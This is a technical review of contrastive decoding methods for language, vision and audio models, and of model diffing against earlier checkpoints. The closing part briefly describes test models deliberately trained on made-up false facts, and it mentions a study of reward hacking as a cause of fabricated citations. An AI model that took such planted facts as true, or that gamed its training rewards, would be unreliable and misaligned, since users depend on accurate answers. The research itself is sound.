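In one control that fits the premise less well, they repeated the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA using only the word embeddings, before any layer has run, as the reference. In LLaMA, that readout depends only on the latest token, yet using it produced 88–94% of DoLa's gain in the share of probability given to correct answers and 67–84% of its gain on a stricter ranking measure. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on finding the layer where a fact appears.

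The scoring also matters. For this test only, Chuang and colleagues left out the softmax that normally follows the subtraction, because the results were better without it. For LLaMA-7B, the share of probability on correct answers was 40.6% with ordinary decoding, 52.2% with DoLa and the softmax, and 63.8% with DoLa and no softmax. Leaving out the softmax therefore accounted for half of LLaMA-7B's reported gain.

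Other controls show that the choice of layer does matter. On FACTOR, where the model picks the factually correct continuation of a passage, the three larger models did worse with a randomly chosen reference layer than with ordinary decoding. In a small GPT-2 model, DoLa itself lowered accuracy on news passages from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the layers of small models are too similar to one another.

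### An almost flat reference

DoLa's rule for choosing a layer favours flat readouts. In the Washington example, the useful layer has a divergence of 0.10 from the last layer, while the flat one has 0.69, the maximum. The rule would pick the flat layer, even though using it as the reference cannot change the answer.

This seems to happen in practice. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, found that on TruthfulQA the rule consistently chose the earliest layer it was allowed to use in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That was layer 16 when the candidates were the upper half of the network, and layer 0 when they were the lower half. They then measured how much information such a reference contains, using two quantities:

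$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x), \qquad O_{25} = \big|\mathrm{Top}_{25}(\text{full}) \cap \mathrm{Top}_{25}(\text{reference})\big|$$

*H* is the entropy, and *O*₂₅ counts how many of the full model's 25 highest-ranked tokens are also among the reference's top 25. The pruned copy in this comparison skips eight layers after the exit point and then runs the remaining ones. These are the averages over 1,000 TriviaQA prompts:

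| | Entropy (nats) | Overlap with the full model's top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1.37 | 25 |
| Early exit | 11.75 | 0.43 |
| Pruned copy | 2.27 | 15.50 |

With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the highest possible entropy is ln 128,000, or 11.76 nats. The early exit's entropy of 11.75 nats equals that of a uniform distribution over about 127,000 tokens. When a distribution is this close to flat, its entropy falls short of the maximum by roughly half the variance of the logits, so the early exit's logits typically differ from their average by only about 0.15. Subtracting them can reorder tokens that were nearly tied but has little other effect.

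Some of this flatness may come from how DoLa computes logits from the layer. The standard readout, the logit lens, first applies the model's final normalisation, which rescales the activation. DoLa's published formula applies the scoring step directly, without this normalisation. If an activation is a tenth of its usual size, its logits are too, and the probabilities come out much flatter. But rescaling the logits cannot change which 25 tokens rank highest, so the low overlap is a separate problem. Even if this early exit were sharpened, it would still mostly favour tokens outside the full model's top 25.

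The two measures are good at detecting a useless reference, but they can't show that a reference is useful. An exact copy of the full model would have an overlap of 25 and an entropy of 1.37, but subtracting it would remove all the model's preferences among plausible tokens (or, in the weighted version, change nothing).

If the early exit's output distribution is almost flat, DoLa should barely change greedy decoding. On TriviaQA, accuracy rose only from 67.00% to 67.29%. But on open-ended TruthfulQA questions, DoLa raised the share of informative answers from 42.03% to 66.46% and lowered the share of truthful ones from 88.86% to 79.11%.

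A repetition penalty may explain part of this. DoLa divides the scores of tokens that have already appeared by 1.2, which lowers a score of 2 by 0.33. Subtracting a flat reference adds about 12 to every score, so the 2 becomes about 14 and the same penalty lowers it by about 2.33. The TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" when unsure. If the software also penalises tokens from the prompt, as common implementations do, a flat reference could discourage that reply without containing any information about the question.

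### Keeping the last layers

Early exits have a further problem in languages other than English. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Contrastive Decoding via Language-Agnostic Layers Skipping*, had Mistral-7B solve maths problems in Chinese and found that its readouts favoured English tokens, with almost no Chinese ones, until the last few layers. Earlier research had suggested that models first process the context, then form a concept for the next word, and then convert it into the target language. An early exit comes before this conversion, so the subtraction partly compares English with Chinese.

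Zhu and colleagues instead skip about an eighth of the layers in the lower half of the network and run all the layers above them. They expect the resulting reference to write fluently but understand the question poorly. They tested different positions for the skipped layers in Mistral-7B, using maths problems in German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese:

| Layers the reference skips | Average accuracy with contrastive decoding |
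|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding, no reference | 33.8% |
| 4–7 | 35.6% |
| 8–11 | 39.0% |
| 12–15 | 39.2% |
| 16–19 | 35.7% |
| 20–23 | 35.3% |
| 24–27 | 33.9% |

Skipping layers just below the middle helped most, and skipping late ones didn't help. The final method chooses where to skip for each problem, either at random within the lower half of the layers or by looking for a sudden drop in the entropy of the readouts. Across 11 languages, the random version raised LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy from 38.5% to 42.7%, while DoLa lowered it to 37.9%. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 10.3% to 11.8% with random skipping and fell to 5.8% with DoLa.

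The language mismatch can't be the only problem with early exits, because DoLa also lowered LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on English school maths problems, from 55.4% to 49.6%. Layer skipping did not reliably improve accuracy on these problems either. The random version scored 53.3% and the entropy version scored 56.0%.

### Are the skipped layers "factual layers"?

PruneCD also keeps the last layers, but it chooses which layers to skip by testing their effect on factual questions. Trying every set of four layers in a 32-layer model would take 35,960 tests, so Yu and colleagues remove one layer at a time and measure how far accuracy falls on TruthfulQA multiple-choice questions set aside for validation. The reference then skips the layers whose removal lowers accuracy most, between three and eight of them in the 8-billion-weight model.

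Before this search, they use perplexity on ordinary text to exclude the half of the layers that the model needs most for fluent language. This should make the contrast more specific to facts, since a model can write the wrong year in a fluent sentence.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Test | Greedy decoding | DoLa | PruneCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 67.00% | 67.29% | 67.49% |
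| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 36.98% | 37.34% | 37.62% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.18% | 78.17% | 81.43% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 88.86% | 79.11% | 92.78% |
| TruthfulQA, informative answers | 42.03% | 66.46% | 85.19% |

PruneCD is the best method in every row, and most of the gains persisted when Yu and colleagues used the same settings for every task. But the gain on TriviaQA is only about 55 more correct answers out of 11,313. Subtracting a copy without the skipped layers helped much more with school maths than with factual recall, though it should have helped most with recall if those layers held the model's facts.

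The main result is the rise in TruthfulQA's combined score from 37.34 to 79.04. Yu and colleagues calculate this score by multiplying the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative. If truthfulness had stayed at 88.86%, the rise in informative answers alone would have brought the score to 75.7, a gain of 38 of the 42 points.

Some of those informative answers contain no new fact. With greedy decoding, the model often replied only "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not informative. With PruneCD, it often added a reason for its uncertainty to this reply, and the automatic judges counted the result as both truthful and informative. The explanation may well help a user more, but it doesn't show that the subtraction recovered a stored fact.

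The same distinction applies to DoLa's original results. Huang points out that for LLaMA-33B, DoLa raised the share of informative answers from 69.0% to 92.4% but lowered truthfulness from 62.5% to 56.4%. (Truthfulness did rise in the other three LLaMA models.)

Yu and colleagues also compared PruneCD with Zhu and colleagues' layer skipping, which does not use factual questions to choose layers. When both skipped the same number of layers and used the same subtraction weight, they scored 67.1% and 67.0% on TriviaQA with the 8-billion-weight model. In the models with 1 and 3 billion weights, PruneCD scored about one point higher. Choosing layers by factual accuracy may therefore help a little, but most of the benefit in the larger model seems to come from using a damaged copy that still runs its last layers.

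Even if PruneCD had improved recall much more, the search would not show where facts are stored. As Hochman and colleagues noted, a layer may be necessary only because it converts an activation into a usable form. Removing layers one at a time can also miss a layer if another can take over its function.

### Better readouts of early layers

Lincroft and colleagues cautioned that a layer can hold information that its readout does not show. *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models* (2025), which adapts DoLa to T5, warns that projecting T5's middle layers onto the vocabulary may not give coherent predictions.

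The tuned lens addresses this by learning a correction for each layer while leaving the model's weights alone:

$$h_j \;\mapsto\; h_j + W_j h_j + b_j$$

Training adjusts *Wⱼ* and *bⱼ* so that the readout of the corrected activation matches the full model's prediction as closely as possible. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) cautions that such readouts measure how accessible a prediction is, not which layers compute it.

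*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much the readout can matter. Its method passes an intermediate activation through the remaining layers with almost none of the original prompt. On multiple-choice science questions, this readout rose above chance at layer 14 and matched the full model's accuracy by layer 18. The logit lens did not begin to rise until layer 21. DoLa's usual choice, layer 16, falls in the gap, where an ordinary readout looks ignorant but the model may already have much of what it needs. (The remaining layers could still add facts from their own weights, so this does not show that layer 18 contains the whole answer.)

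The tuned lens reached 70.60% on the science questions it was trained on, but at most 52.63% on a set of yes-or-no questions, where SimLens reached 84.86%. Even when a tuned lens decodes a layer well, it could be a poor reference for contrastive decoding, because training moves its output closer to the full model's prediction and the method relies on the difference between the two.

*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) also improves on DoLa, keeping its readouts but selecting the layer whose attention is most concentrated on a few earlier tokens. In LLaMA-7B, this was usually one of layers 22 to 30, whereas DoLa chose layer 16 more than 80% of the time. On TruthfulQA, the share of probability on correct answers was 62.8%, compared with 56.5% for DoLa and 40.4% for ordinary decoding.

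On Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, the new rule scored within half a point of DoLa on that measure. On FACTOR's Wikipedia passages, every version of layer contrast lowered LLaMA-65B's accuracy, from 72.1% with ordinary decoding to 70.4–71.1%. All these tests were multiple choice, so they don't show whether the rule improves the answers a model writes.

### What grows in the late layers

DoLa assumes that a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be factual. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Alignment Paradox* by comparing correct and incorrect answers to which Mistral-7B gave an average token probability of at least 95%. For both kinds, the gap between the two highest logits stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. Selecting confident answers guarantees a large final gap but doesn't determine when it appears. Because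 the gap appeared as late for wrong answers as for right ones, subtracting an early layer would reward both.

Huang and colleagues also tried DoLa on 4,422 factual questions with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. It reduced confident errors from 324 to 297 (8.3%), the largest reduction among the five methods they tried, and 97.1% of correct answers stayed correct. But if the model originally answered more than about 930 of the questions (21%) correctly, DoLa lost more correct answers than it removed confident errors.

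The plausibility constraint makes confident errors especially hard to fix. Once the full model gives one token more than 91% probability, no other token can meet the usual threshold of a tenth of that probability, whichever reference the researcher subtracts.

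## Does subtracting the response to a noised or blank input isolate what the model perceived?

Researchers can also make a weaker reference by degrading the input instead of the network. The full model gets a question with a passage, photograph or recording, and the reference gets the same question with that evidence removed or corrupted. The difference between their scores should be what the evidence contributed. The text versions show most clearly what the subtraction measures.

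### Subtracting a blank prompt

Suppose a language model labels film reviews and tends to answer "positive" whatever the review says. Contextual calibration measures this tendency by running the same prompt with a content-free input, such as "N/A", in place of the review. It then scores each label *y* for a review *x* by

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \log p(y\mid x) - \log p(y\mid \text{blank})$$

Suppose the model gives a review a 55% chance of being positive and a 45% chance of being negative, but gives the input "N/A" 70% and 30%. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.79 for "positive" and 1.5 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative".

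The blank prompt is the same for every review, so the correction always subtracts the same amount, here 0.85, from the log-odds of "positive" (the gap between the two labels' logits). This moves the threshold between the labels without changing the order of the reviews from most to least positive. Accuracy can rise a lot if the old threshold was badly placed, but the model gets no better at telling good reviews from bad ones.

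Pointwise mutual information applies the same formula to longer answers. The reference is the answer's probability after a stock phrase such as "The answer is", without the question. This prevents an answer from scoring well only because it is a common phrase. But a high score means that the question made the answer *more* likely, and such an answer need not be right. An answer that goes from one in a million to one in a thousand scores higher than one that goes from 10% to 60%.

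### Taking the passage away

Context-aware decoding uses O'Brien and Lewis's formula, in which β is the weight of the subtraction. The full model gets a passage and a question, and the reference gets only the question.

Suppose a leaflet wrongly dates the opening of the Eiffel Tower to 1898 (it opened in 1889). With made-up probabilities and β = 1, the subtraction gives:

| Answer | With the leaflet | Without it | Log difference | Share of the two after subtraction |
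|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1889* | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.47 | 2% |
| *1898* | 0.40 | 0.01 | 3.69 | 98% |

The full model would have answered correctly by a narrow margin. The subtraction favors whatever the leaflet made more likely, and the leaflet made *1898* forty times as likely. The plausibility constraint doesn't help, because both years are plausible under the full model.

Huang points out that the same subtraction can make an answer more faithful to its source but less true. Whether this is a fault depends on the question, since the leaflet's date of 1898 is the right answer to "When did the tower open, according to this leaflet?" Huang recommends testing such methods on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer. A test with only correct passages cannot distinguish reliance on the passage from accuracy.

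### Four ways to degrade a picture

A multimodal model turns a photograph into several hundred visual tokens, which its language model processes along with the question. These models often mention objects that are not in the picture, an error known as object hallucination. A common explanation is that the language model relies on which objects usually appear together, so a dining table leads it to mention chairs.

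Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, compared four methods that try to subtract this habit. All four use the same formula as context-aware decoding and differ only in the reference:

| Method | What the reference receives |
|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) | The photograph with heavy random noise added |
| Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) | The intact photograph, with an instruction to act as "a confused objects detector" |
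| Self-introspective decoding (SID) | Only the visual tokens that get the least attention in an early layer (100 of 576 in LLaVA-1.5) |
| Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) | Only the visual tokens that get unusually high attention, with the rest set to zero |

SID discards the tokens that get the most attention. AvisC does nearly the opposite and keeps them as "blind" tokens, on the view that they attract attention but carry little information about the objects in question.

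The argument for all four is that the full model's score combines language habits with visual evidence, and the reference's score contains mostly the habits. Subtracting one from the other should leave the visual evidence. This requires the reference to lose the evidence and keep everything else. If it keeps a share *k* of the evidence, and the damage also changes its score by some unrelated amount *d*, a simple additive model gives

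$$\Delta = (1-k)\times\text{visual evidence} - d$$

An intact photograph could leave *k* close to 1, so that little evidence survives the subtraction. Heavy noise could make *d* large.

### More answers of "Yes"

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The object is in the image for half of the questions. For the other half, the absent object is chosen at random, because it is common, or because it often appears alongside objects that are in the image. Questions of the last kind, called adversarial, are the hardest.

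Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, tested how noising the photograph changes LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers. On the questions with random objects, the model answered "Yes" 28.2% of the time with noised photographs, compared with 39.2% with clean ones. If noise brought out language habits, the model should have claimed to see more absent objects, but noise mostly made it miss things. In one example, the model wrongly counted four uncut fruits in a clean picture, then three, two and none as the noise increased. With VCD, the answer was still four.

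Subtracting a run that favours "No" raises the score of "Yes". VCD increased the share of "Yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% because the model had been answering "Yes" too rarely. On adversarial questions about photographs from GQA, another dataset, the model already answered "Yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that share to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

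To test whether more "Yes" answers could explain the gains, Yin and colleagues tried two sham treatments. One adds a request to answer "Yes" if possible. The other changes the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities are close. Neither uses any additional information from the picture. These are the accuracies for LLaVA-1.5-7B on photographs from COCO, a large collection with labelled objects, all with greedy decoding:

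| Method | Random objects | Common objects | Adversarial objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
| SID | 87.9% | 85.1% | 82.3% |
| Request to say "Yes" | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| "Yes" when close | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

The second sham method beats both real methods, VCD and SID, in every column. VCD and SID also do worse than ordinary decoding on the adversarial objects, where the model is most likely to rely on language habits and a remedy for those habits should help most.

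Many papers report larger gains because they compare against sampling. For a question about a mobile phone that was not in the picture, the model gave "No" a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so sampling gives the wrong answer about one time in eleven. The plausibility constraint removes "Yes" because 8.8% is just under a tenth of 91.2%, so the model always answers correctly, even without subtraction.

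On COCO's random objects, the constraint alone raised accuracy under sampling from 83.6% to 85.4%, while full VCD reached 87.8%. Yin and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The extra "Yes" answers could explain the rest. Either way, greedy decoding reached 87.1% without a second run of the model.

### Does the shift single out the mistakes?

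Overall accuracy can't show whether the subtraction treats right and wrong answers differently. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, therefore looked at individual answers. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 POPE questions and took the ones it answered "Yes", about 260 wrongly and 3,453 correctly. For each, they calculated how far the subtraction moved the margin between the two answers:

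$$\Delta = \big(s^{\text{Yes}} - s^{\text{No}}\big)_{\text{full model}} - \big(s^{\text{Yes}} - s^{\text{No}}\big)_{\text{reference}}$$

A positive Δ pushes the answer towards "Yes". A useful method should push wrong answers away from "Yes" more than correct ones. The selectivity score in the table is the probability that it does this for a random pair of one wrong and one correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

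| Method | Selectivity | Average shift, wrong "Yes" | Average shift, correct "Yes" | Wrong answers pushed towards "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD is barely distinguishable from chance, and it made the model more confident in almost every wrong answer. ICD's shifts are in the right direction on average but tiny compared with the model's typical margin of 3.16. The test can detect a method that works. Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift from a probe trained to detect whether the object was present, and it scored about 0.89.

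As a structureless control, they then replaced every question's shift Δ with the same constant, which contains no information about the question or the picture. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for both VCD and ICD, and 85.89% for SID. Finding the best constant requires the right answers, but using a method's own average shift as the constant doesn't, and this gave 86.48% for VCD and 86.43% for SID. Letting the shift vary from question to question therefore lowered accuracy for these two methods, though it raised accuracy by 0.11 points for ICD. A constant shift does what contextual calibration does, without a second picture or a second run.

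Bendre and colleagues argue that the signal cancels because the reference still encodes whether the object is present. A probe on ICD's reference detected the object with a score of 0.940, close to the 0.958 at layer 8 of the full model, which is unsurprising because ICD leaves the photograph intact. The explanation is less convincing for VCD and SID, where the scores dropped to 0.777 and 0.799. Their references had lost much of the information about the object, so subtracting them should have left some of the object signal.

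Alternatively, the subtraction may recover visual evidence, but only as the model interpreted it. VCD's average shift over all 9,000 questions was +1.23. Since the average for "Yes" answers was about +3.6, the average for "No" answers must have been about −0.4. The shift therefore tends to follow the model's answer, which would not happen if the subtraction only changed the threshold. If the model mistook a coat stand for a chair, the clean photograph raised its score for "Yes", just as the leaflet raised the score for *1898*. The probe could often detect from the model's activations that the object was absent, but this information had not reached the model's answer, so comparing two answers could not recover it.

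### Captions and matched noise

Bendre and colleagues also asked LLaVA to describe 500 photographs and scored the captions by CHAIR-S, the percentage that mention at least one object not in the photograph. Lower scores are better. Their second structureless control replaced the subtraction's adjustments with random noise of the same average and spread, and kept the plausibility constraint.

| Method | CHAIR-S |
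|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 |
| VCD | 57.2 |
| Noise matched to VCD | 51.4 |
| SID | 51.8 |
| Noise matched to SID | 51.5 |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 |

With 500 captions, chance can easily move a score by two points, so SID, its matched noise and the constraint alone are hard to tell apart. VCD scores nearly six points worse than its matched noise. That noise typically changes a logit by only about 0.4, so it should do little more than the constraint alone. VCD's real adjustments therefore seem to have made the captions worse than no adjustment would have.

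SID does slightly better when judged on the ten most likely tokens at each step than on its finished captions. Among those tokens, it raised the scores of 58.7% of the objects that were in the picture and lowered the scores of 61.2% of the objects that were not. Among the objects that ended up in the captions, it raised the scores of slightly more than half of those that were not in the picture, but this sample is biased because decoding favours tokens whose scores went up.

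### A test without a yes/no threshold

*CONCOR* avoids the tendency to say "Yes" by using multiple choice. Chen and colleagues showed a model 2,000 photographs, each with five objects labelled A to E, of which only one was present. If Δ is the change in an option's logit from the reference to the full model, their margin is

$$\text{margin} = \Delta_{\text{present}} - \text{average of } \Delta_{\text{absent}}$$

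Adding a constant to all five options leaves this unchanged. A positive margin means that the subtraction favours the object that is really there. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy at β = 1 | Accuracy at β = 3 | Share of questions with a positive margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 71.1% | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | 69.2% | 63.3% | 41.6% | −0.029 |
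| ICD | 77.5% | 83.2% | 93.6% | 0.393 |
| SID | 81.5% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 1.279 |
| AvisC | 83.1% | 87.2% | 98.3% | 3.254 |

SID corrected 288 wrong answers but made 81 right answers wrong, which may be why a heavier weight hurt its performance. AvisC corrected 255 and made only 15 wrong. AvisC's margin was positive for more than 90% of questions in all four models that Chen and colleagues tested. ICD was much less consistent. In InstructBLIP-13B, its margin was positive for only 5.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

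### How far the two studies conflict

*CONCOR* seems to show that three of the four methods work, while Bendre and colleagues conclude that contrastive decoding does not reduce hallucination at all. The two studies directly conflict only over ICD and SID, because both find VCD useless and Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC. Both studies also rank SID first, then ICD, then VCD.

Some of the disagreement about SID comes from the yes/no format, where results depend on both the threshold and how well the scores separate present objects from absent ones. SID pushed wrong answers towards "Yes" by 1.61 and correct ones by 3.11. In a yes/no test, the shift in wrong answers is harmful. But subtracting 2.4 from every shift would move wrong answers towards "No" by about 0.8 and correct ones towards "Yes" by about 0.7. Multiple choice has no such threshold, so only the difference of 1.5 between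 the two shifts matters.

*CONCOR*'s margin has a different weakness, because a reference that contains no information can score well on it. If the reference gives all five options the same logit *c*, then

$$\text{margin} = (s_{\text{present}} - c) - (\text{average of } s_{\text{absent}} - c) = s_{\text{present}} - \text{average of } s_{\text{absent}}$$

This is the full model's own preference. It is positive whenever the model scores the right object above the average of the four wrong ones, which is an easy condition to meet.

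The accuracies don't rule this out, because Chen and colleagues sampled the answers at a temperature of 1. The subtraction would only sharpen the full model's probabilities, as it does with any flat reference, and sharpening helps a model that samples. Suppose the model gives the right object a probability of 50% and each of the others 12.5%. Each question appears five times with the options in different positions, and counts as correct if at least three answers are right. Without subtraction, that happens half the time. Subtracting a flat reference with β = 1 squares the probabilities before they are renormalized, which raises the right object to 80% and the chance that the question counts as correct to 94%.

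ICD and AvisC fit this pattern because both improve with a heavier weight. In the questions that AvisC corrected, the subtraction also raised every option's logit, by 17.44 for the object in the picture, 16.16 for its strongest rival and 14.49 for the rest. All five letters must have had much lower logits in the reference, perhaps because a model with most of its visual tokens set to zero no longer treats the prompt as a multiple-choice question. The reference logits could be nearly equal across the five letters, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether they were.

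Their POPE results have the same ambiguity. AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model recognised from 74.36% to 76.02%, and lowered false claims about absent ones from 8.11% to 7.04%. Sharpening a sampled answer can improve both rates, though moving a threshold can't. AvisC's overall accuracy was 84.49% and SID's was 84.70%, both below the 85.49% that Bendre and colleagues got from the same model on COCO-based POPE questions with greedy decoding alone.

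AvisC's captions suggest that sharpening is not the full explanation. Sharpening should make captions more like greedy ones, which usually contain fewer hallucinations. But on AMBER, another captioning test, 48.0% of AvisC's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for ordinary sampling and 39.0% for SID. Chen and colleagues found that the model hallucinated more when it continued from text that AvisC had begun, 23.28% of the time instead of 21.26%, so a method that helps at one token can still make the whole caption worse.

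Running *CONCOR* with a constant reference, and again with greedy answers, would show how much of AvisC's advantage comes from its choice of visual tokens. Until then, there is better evidence for SID than for AvisC that subtraction does more than sharpen or shift the answers, because SID's subtraction changes which objects rank highest, more often than not in the right direction. On POPE, though, SID gained only 0.4 points over greedy decoding, less than a constant reference did.

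### When the reference has no recording

Audio models provide a test without the complication of sampling. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, compared four references against greedy decoding in three models. These are the average accuracies on SAKURA, which asks about animals, emotions, speakers' genders and languages:

| Reference | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
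|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 69.6% | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| No recording | 82.7% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Noised recording | 77.6% | 78.1% | 76.3% |
| Instruction to ignore the recording | 76.6% | 73.7% | 73.0% |
| Earlier layer (DoLa) | 76.4% | 70.9% | 67.4% |

Only Qwen2.5-Omni gained much. To find out why, Lin and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type. Qwen's often included a false claim that there was no recording, or a statement that it was guessing. The two most effective references, the missing recording and the noised one, corrected 41.2% of the false claims and 34.2% of the guesses. They corrected only about a fifth of the wrong answers that were stated confidently or supported with faulty reasoning. Nearly all of the other two models' errors were of these last two types.

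The first word of the answer explains much of this. Without a recording, "Hmm" was among Qwen's ten most likely opening tokens more than 80% of the time, and "Sorry" more than 20% of the time. Subtracting these predictions makes hesitant openings less likely. Among answers that wrongly claimed there was no recording, 56.0% became correct when the first word changed, compared with 10.5% when it did not. For errors caused by faulty reasoning, changing the first word made almost no difference.

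The improvement is largest for emotions, where accuracy rose from 22.6% to 52.0%. But much of the overall improvement seems to come from getting the model to use a recording it could already interpret. A reference that includes the recording can also do this. DoLa's reference is an early layer from a run that receives the whole recording, and it still produced about half of Qwen's gain.

### Matching the degradation to the question

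Removing the recording removes the sounds along with their order, pitch and loudness, so the difference between the two responses reflects all of these at once. Altering fewer of these properties should give a more specific difference. Grace, Huo and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding*, tried 105 ways of altering a recording, including filters, echoes, shuffling and changes of speed.

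For questions about which sound came first, the best reference was the recording played backwards. It raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 74.7% to 81.4%, while removing the recording gave 76.7%. Reversal keeps the same stretch of sound but changes its order, so much of what the two runs share should cancel. It also supplies the opposite order instead of none. If the order contributes *e* to the margin in the original and −*e* in the reversed version, the difference is

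$$e - (-e) = 2e$$

Shuffling ten segments of the recording, which scrambles the order without reversing it, gave 79.1%. This suggests that most of the gain comes from losing the order.

For questions about whether a sound was present, raising the recording's pitch by two octaves worked best for Audio Flamingo 3 (69.5% to 73.9%), and removing the recording did for Qwen2-Audio (67.8% to 72.4%). Playing the recording backwards was not among the best references. No reference helped much with questions about the attributes of sounds, where both models scored close to chance.

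The questions about presence have the same threshold problem as POPE. With a standard prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered "Yes" to 90.4% of them, although the right answer to half of them was "No". Asking for exactly one word, yes or no, lowered this to 71.0% and raised accuracy from 56.9% to 67.9%. Subtracting the model's response without a recording then lowered the share of "Yes" answers to 51.8%. Subtracting a constant instead might have had the same effect, but Grace and colleagues did not try it.

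One way to choose the reference automatically for each question is to pick the altered recording whose predictions differ most from the original's, much as DoLa picks a layer. This favoured the harshest distortions and gave unstable results. A small network trained on the model's activations to choose among four references did better, raising Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on presence questions from 72.4% to 76.7%. However, it was trained on about 7,500 questions with known answers. If one reference tends to produce "Yes" and another "No", choosing a reference amounts to choosing an answer, so the network may partly be answering the questions itself. Comparing it with a probe trained on the same activations to answer "Yes" or "No" directly would help test this.

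The reference can also come from training. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* that artificial noise imitates real hallucinations poorly. They instead use answers that contain hallucinations to train the part of a multimodal model that passes the picture to the language model, then subtract the resulting predictions. With training on only these answers, LLaVA-1.5's average over six tests rose from 35.69 to 36.59, whereas VCD lowered it to 35.30. The gain is small, and it depends on labelled examples of mistakes, which supply information that a noised or blank picture does not contain.

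## Which earlier model should a fine-tuned model be compared with?

An earlier version of the same model is a less disruptive reference than a noised or blank input, because researchers run it unaltered. Model diffing compares a model with such a version to find out what fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) changed. Researchers can compare the weights, the activations or the logits, but in each case the difference includes the effects of everything that happened to the model between the two versions.

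Suppose a developer trains a model on web text, teaches it to chat, and then fine-tunes it on medical questions. A researcher suspects that the medical training made it overconfident, and has four possible references:

| Reference | Question it answers | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| The pretrained base | What did all the later training change? | Chat format, instruction following, refusals, general skill |
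| The chat model just before the medical training | What did the last round of training change? | Medical vocabulary, the style of the new answers, side effects of any further training |
| A copy of the chat model, fine-tuned by the same recipe on other data | What did the medical data in particular change? | Every other difference between the two datasets, and chance variation between training runs |
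| A different chat model | How does this model differ from another one? | Architecture, training data and the whole training history |

To test this suspicion, the best reference would be a copy of the model trained on the same medical questions but with more cautious answers. Few researchers have one, because making it means repeating the training.

Outsiders often cannot get the earlier models they need for a comparison. Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its base private, so *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses three open model families to study whether training after pretraining makes models invent more references. Each family has a base checkpoint and one checkpoint from each of three later stages: training on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. A researcher can compare the four checkpoints to see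 at which stage a behaviour appears.

### Traces of narrow training

Researchers usually test diffing methods on models they have deliberately given one odd property, so they know what the method should find. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 of these models. Some had learned false facts, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees, from made-up documents. Another had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

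They ran each model and its reference on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations, separately for each of the first five token positions *j*:

$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{reference}}(x)\big]$$

Translating this average into tokens gave words about the training topic. Adding the average to the model's activations during generation produced text that resembled the training data. An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified at least the broad aim of the training for 91% of the test models. Without the results, it did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

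These tests compared each fine-tuned model with the chat model it was trained from. For five of the false facts, they also used the pretrained base as the reference, so the difference included all of the chat training as well. This made the trace weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

This result may not help someone who has only the base model, because the paper treats it as a warning about the test models. Their narrow training left a trace strong enough to obscure the effects of chat training, which on its own left little or no readable trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 training documents substantially weakened the trace of the narrow training, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the general topic. (Some of the models also learned the false facts less well from the mixed data.) The choice between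 base and chat model therefore hardly mattered for these unusually easy-to-read test models, but it could matter much more for a realistic fine-tune.

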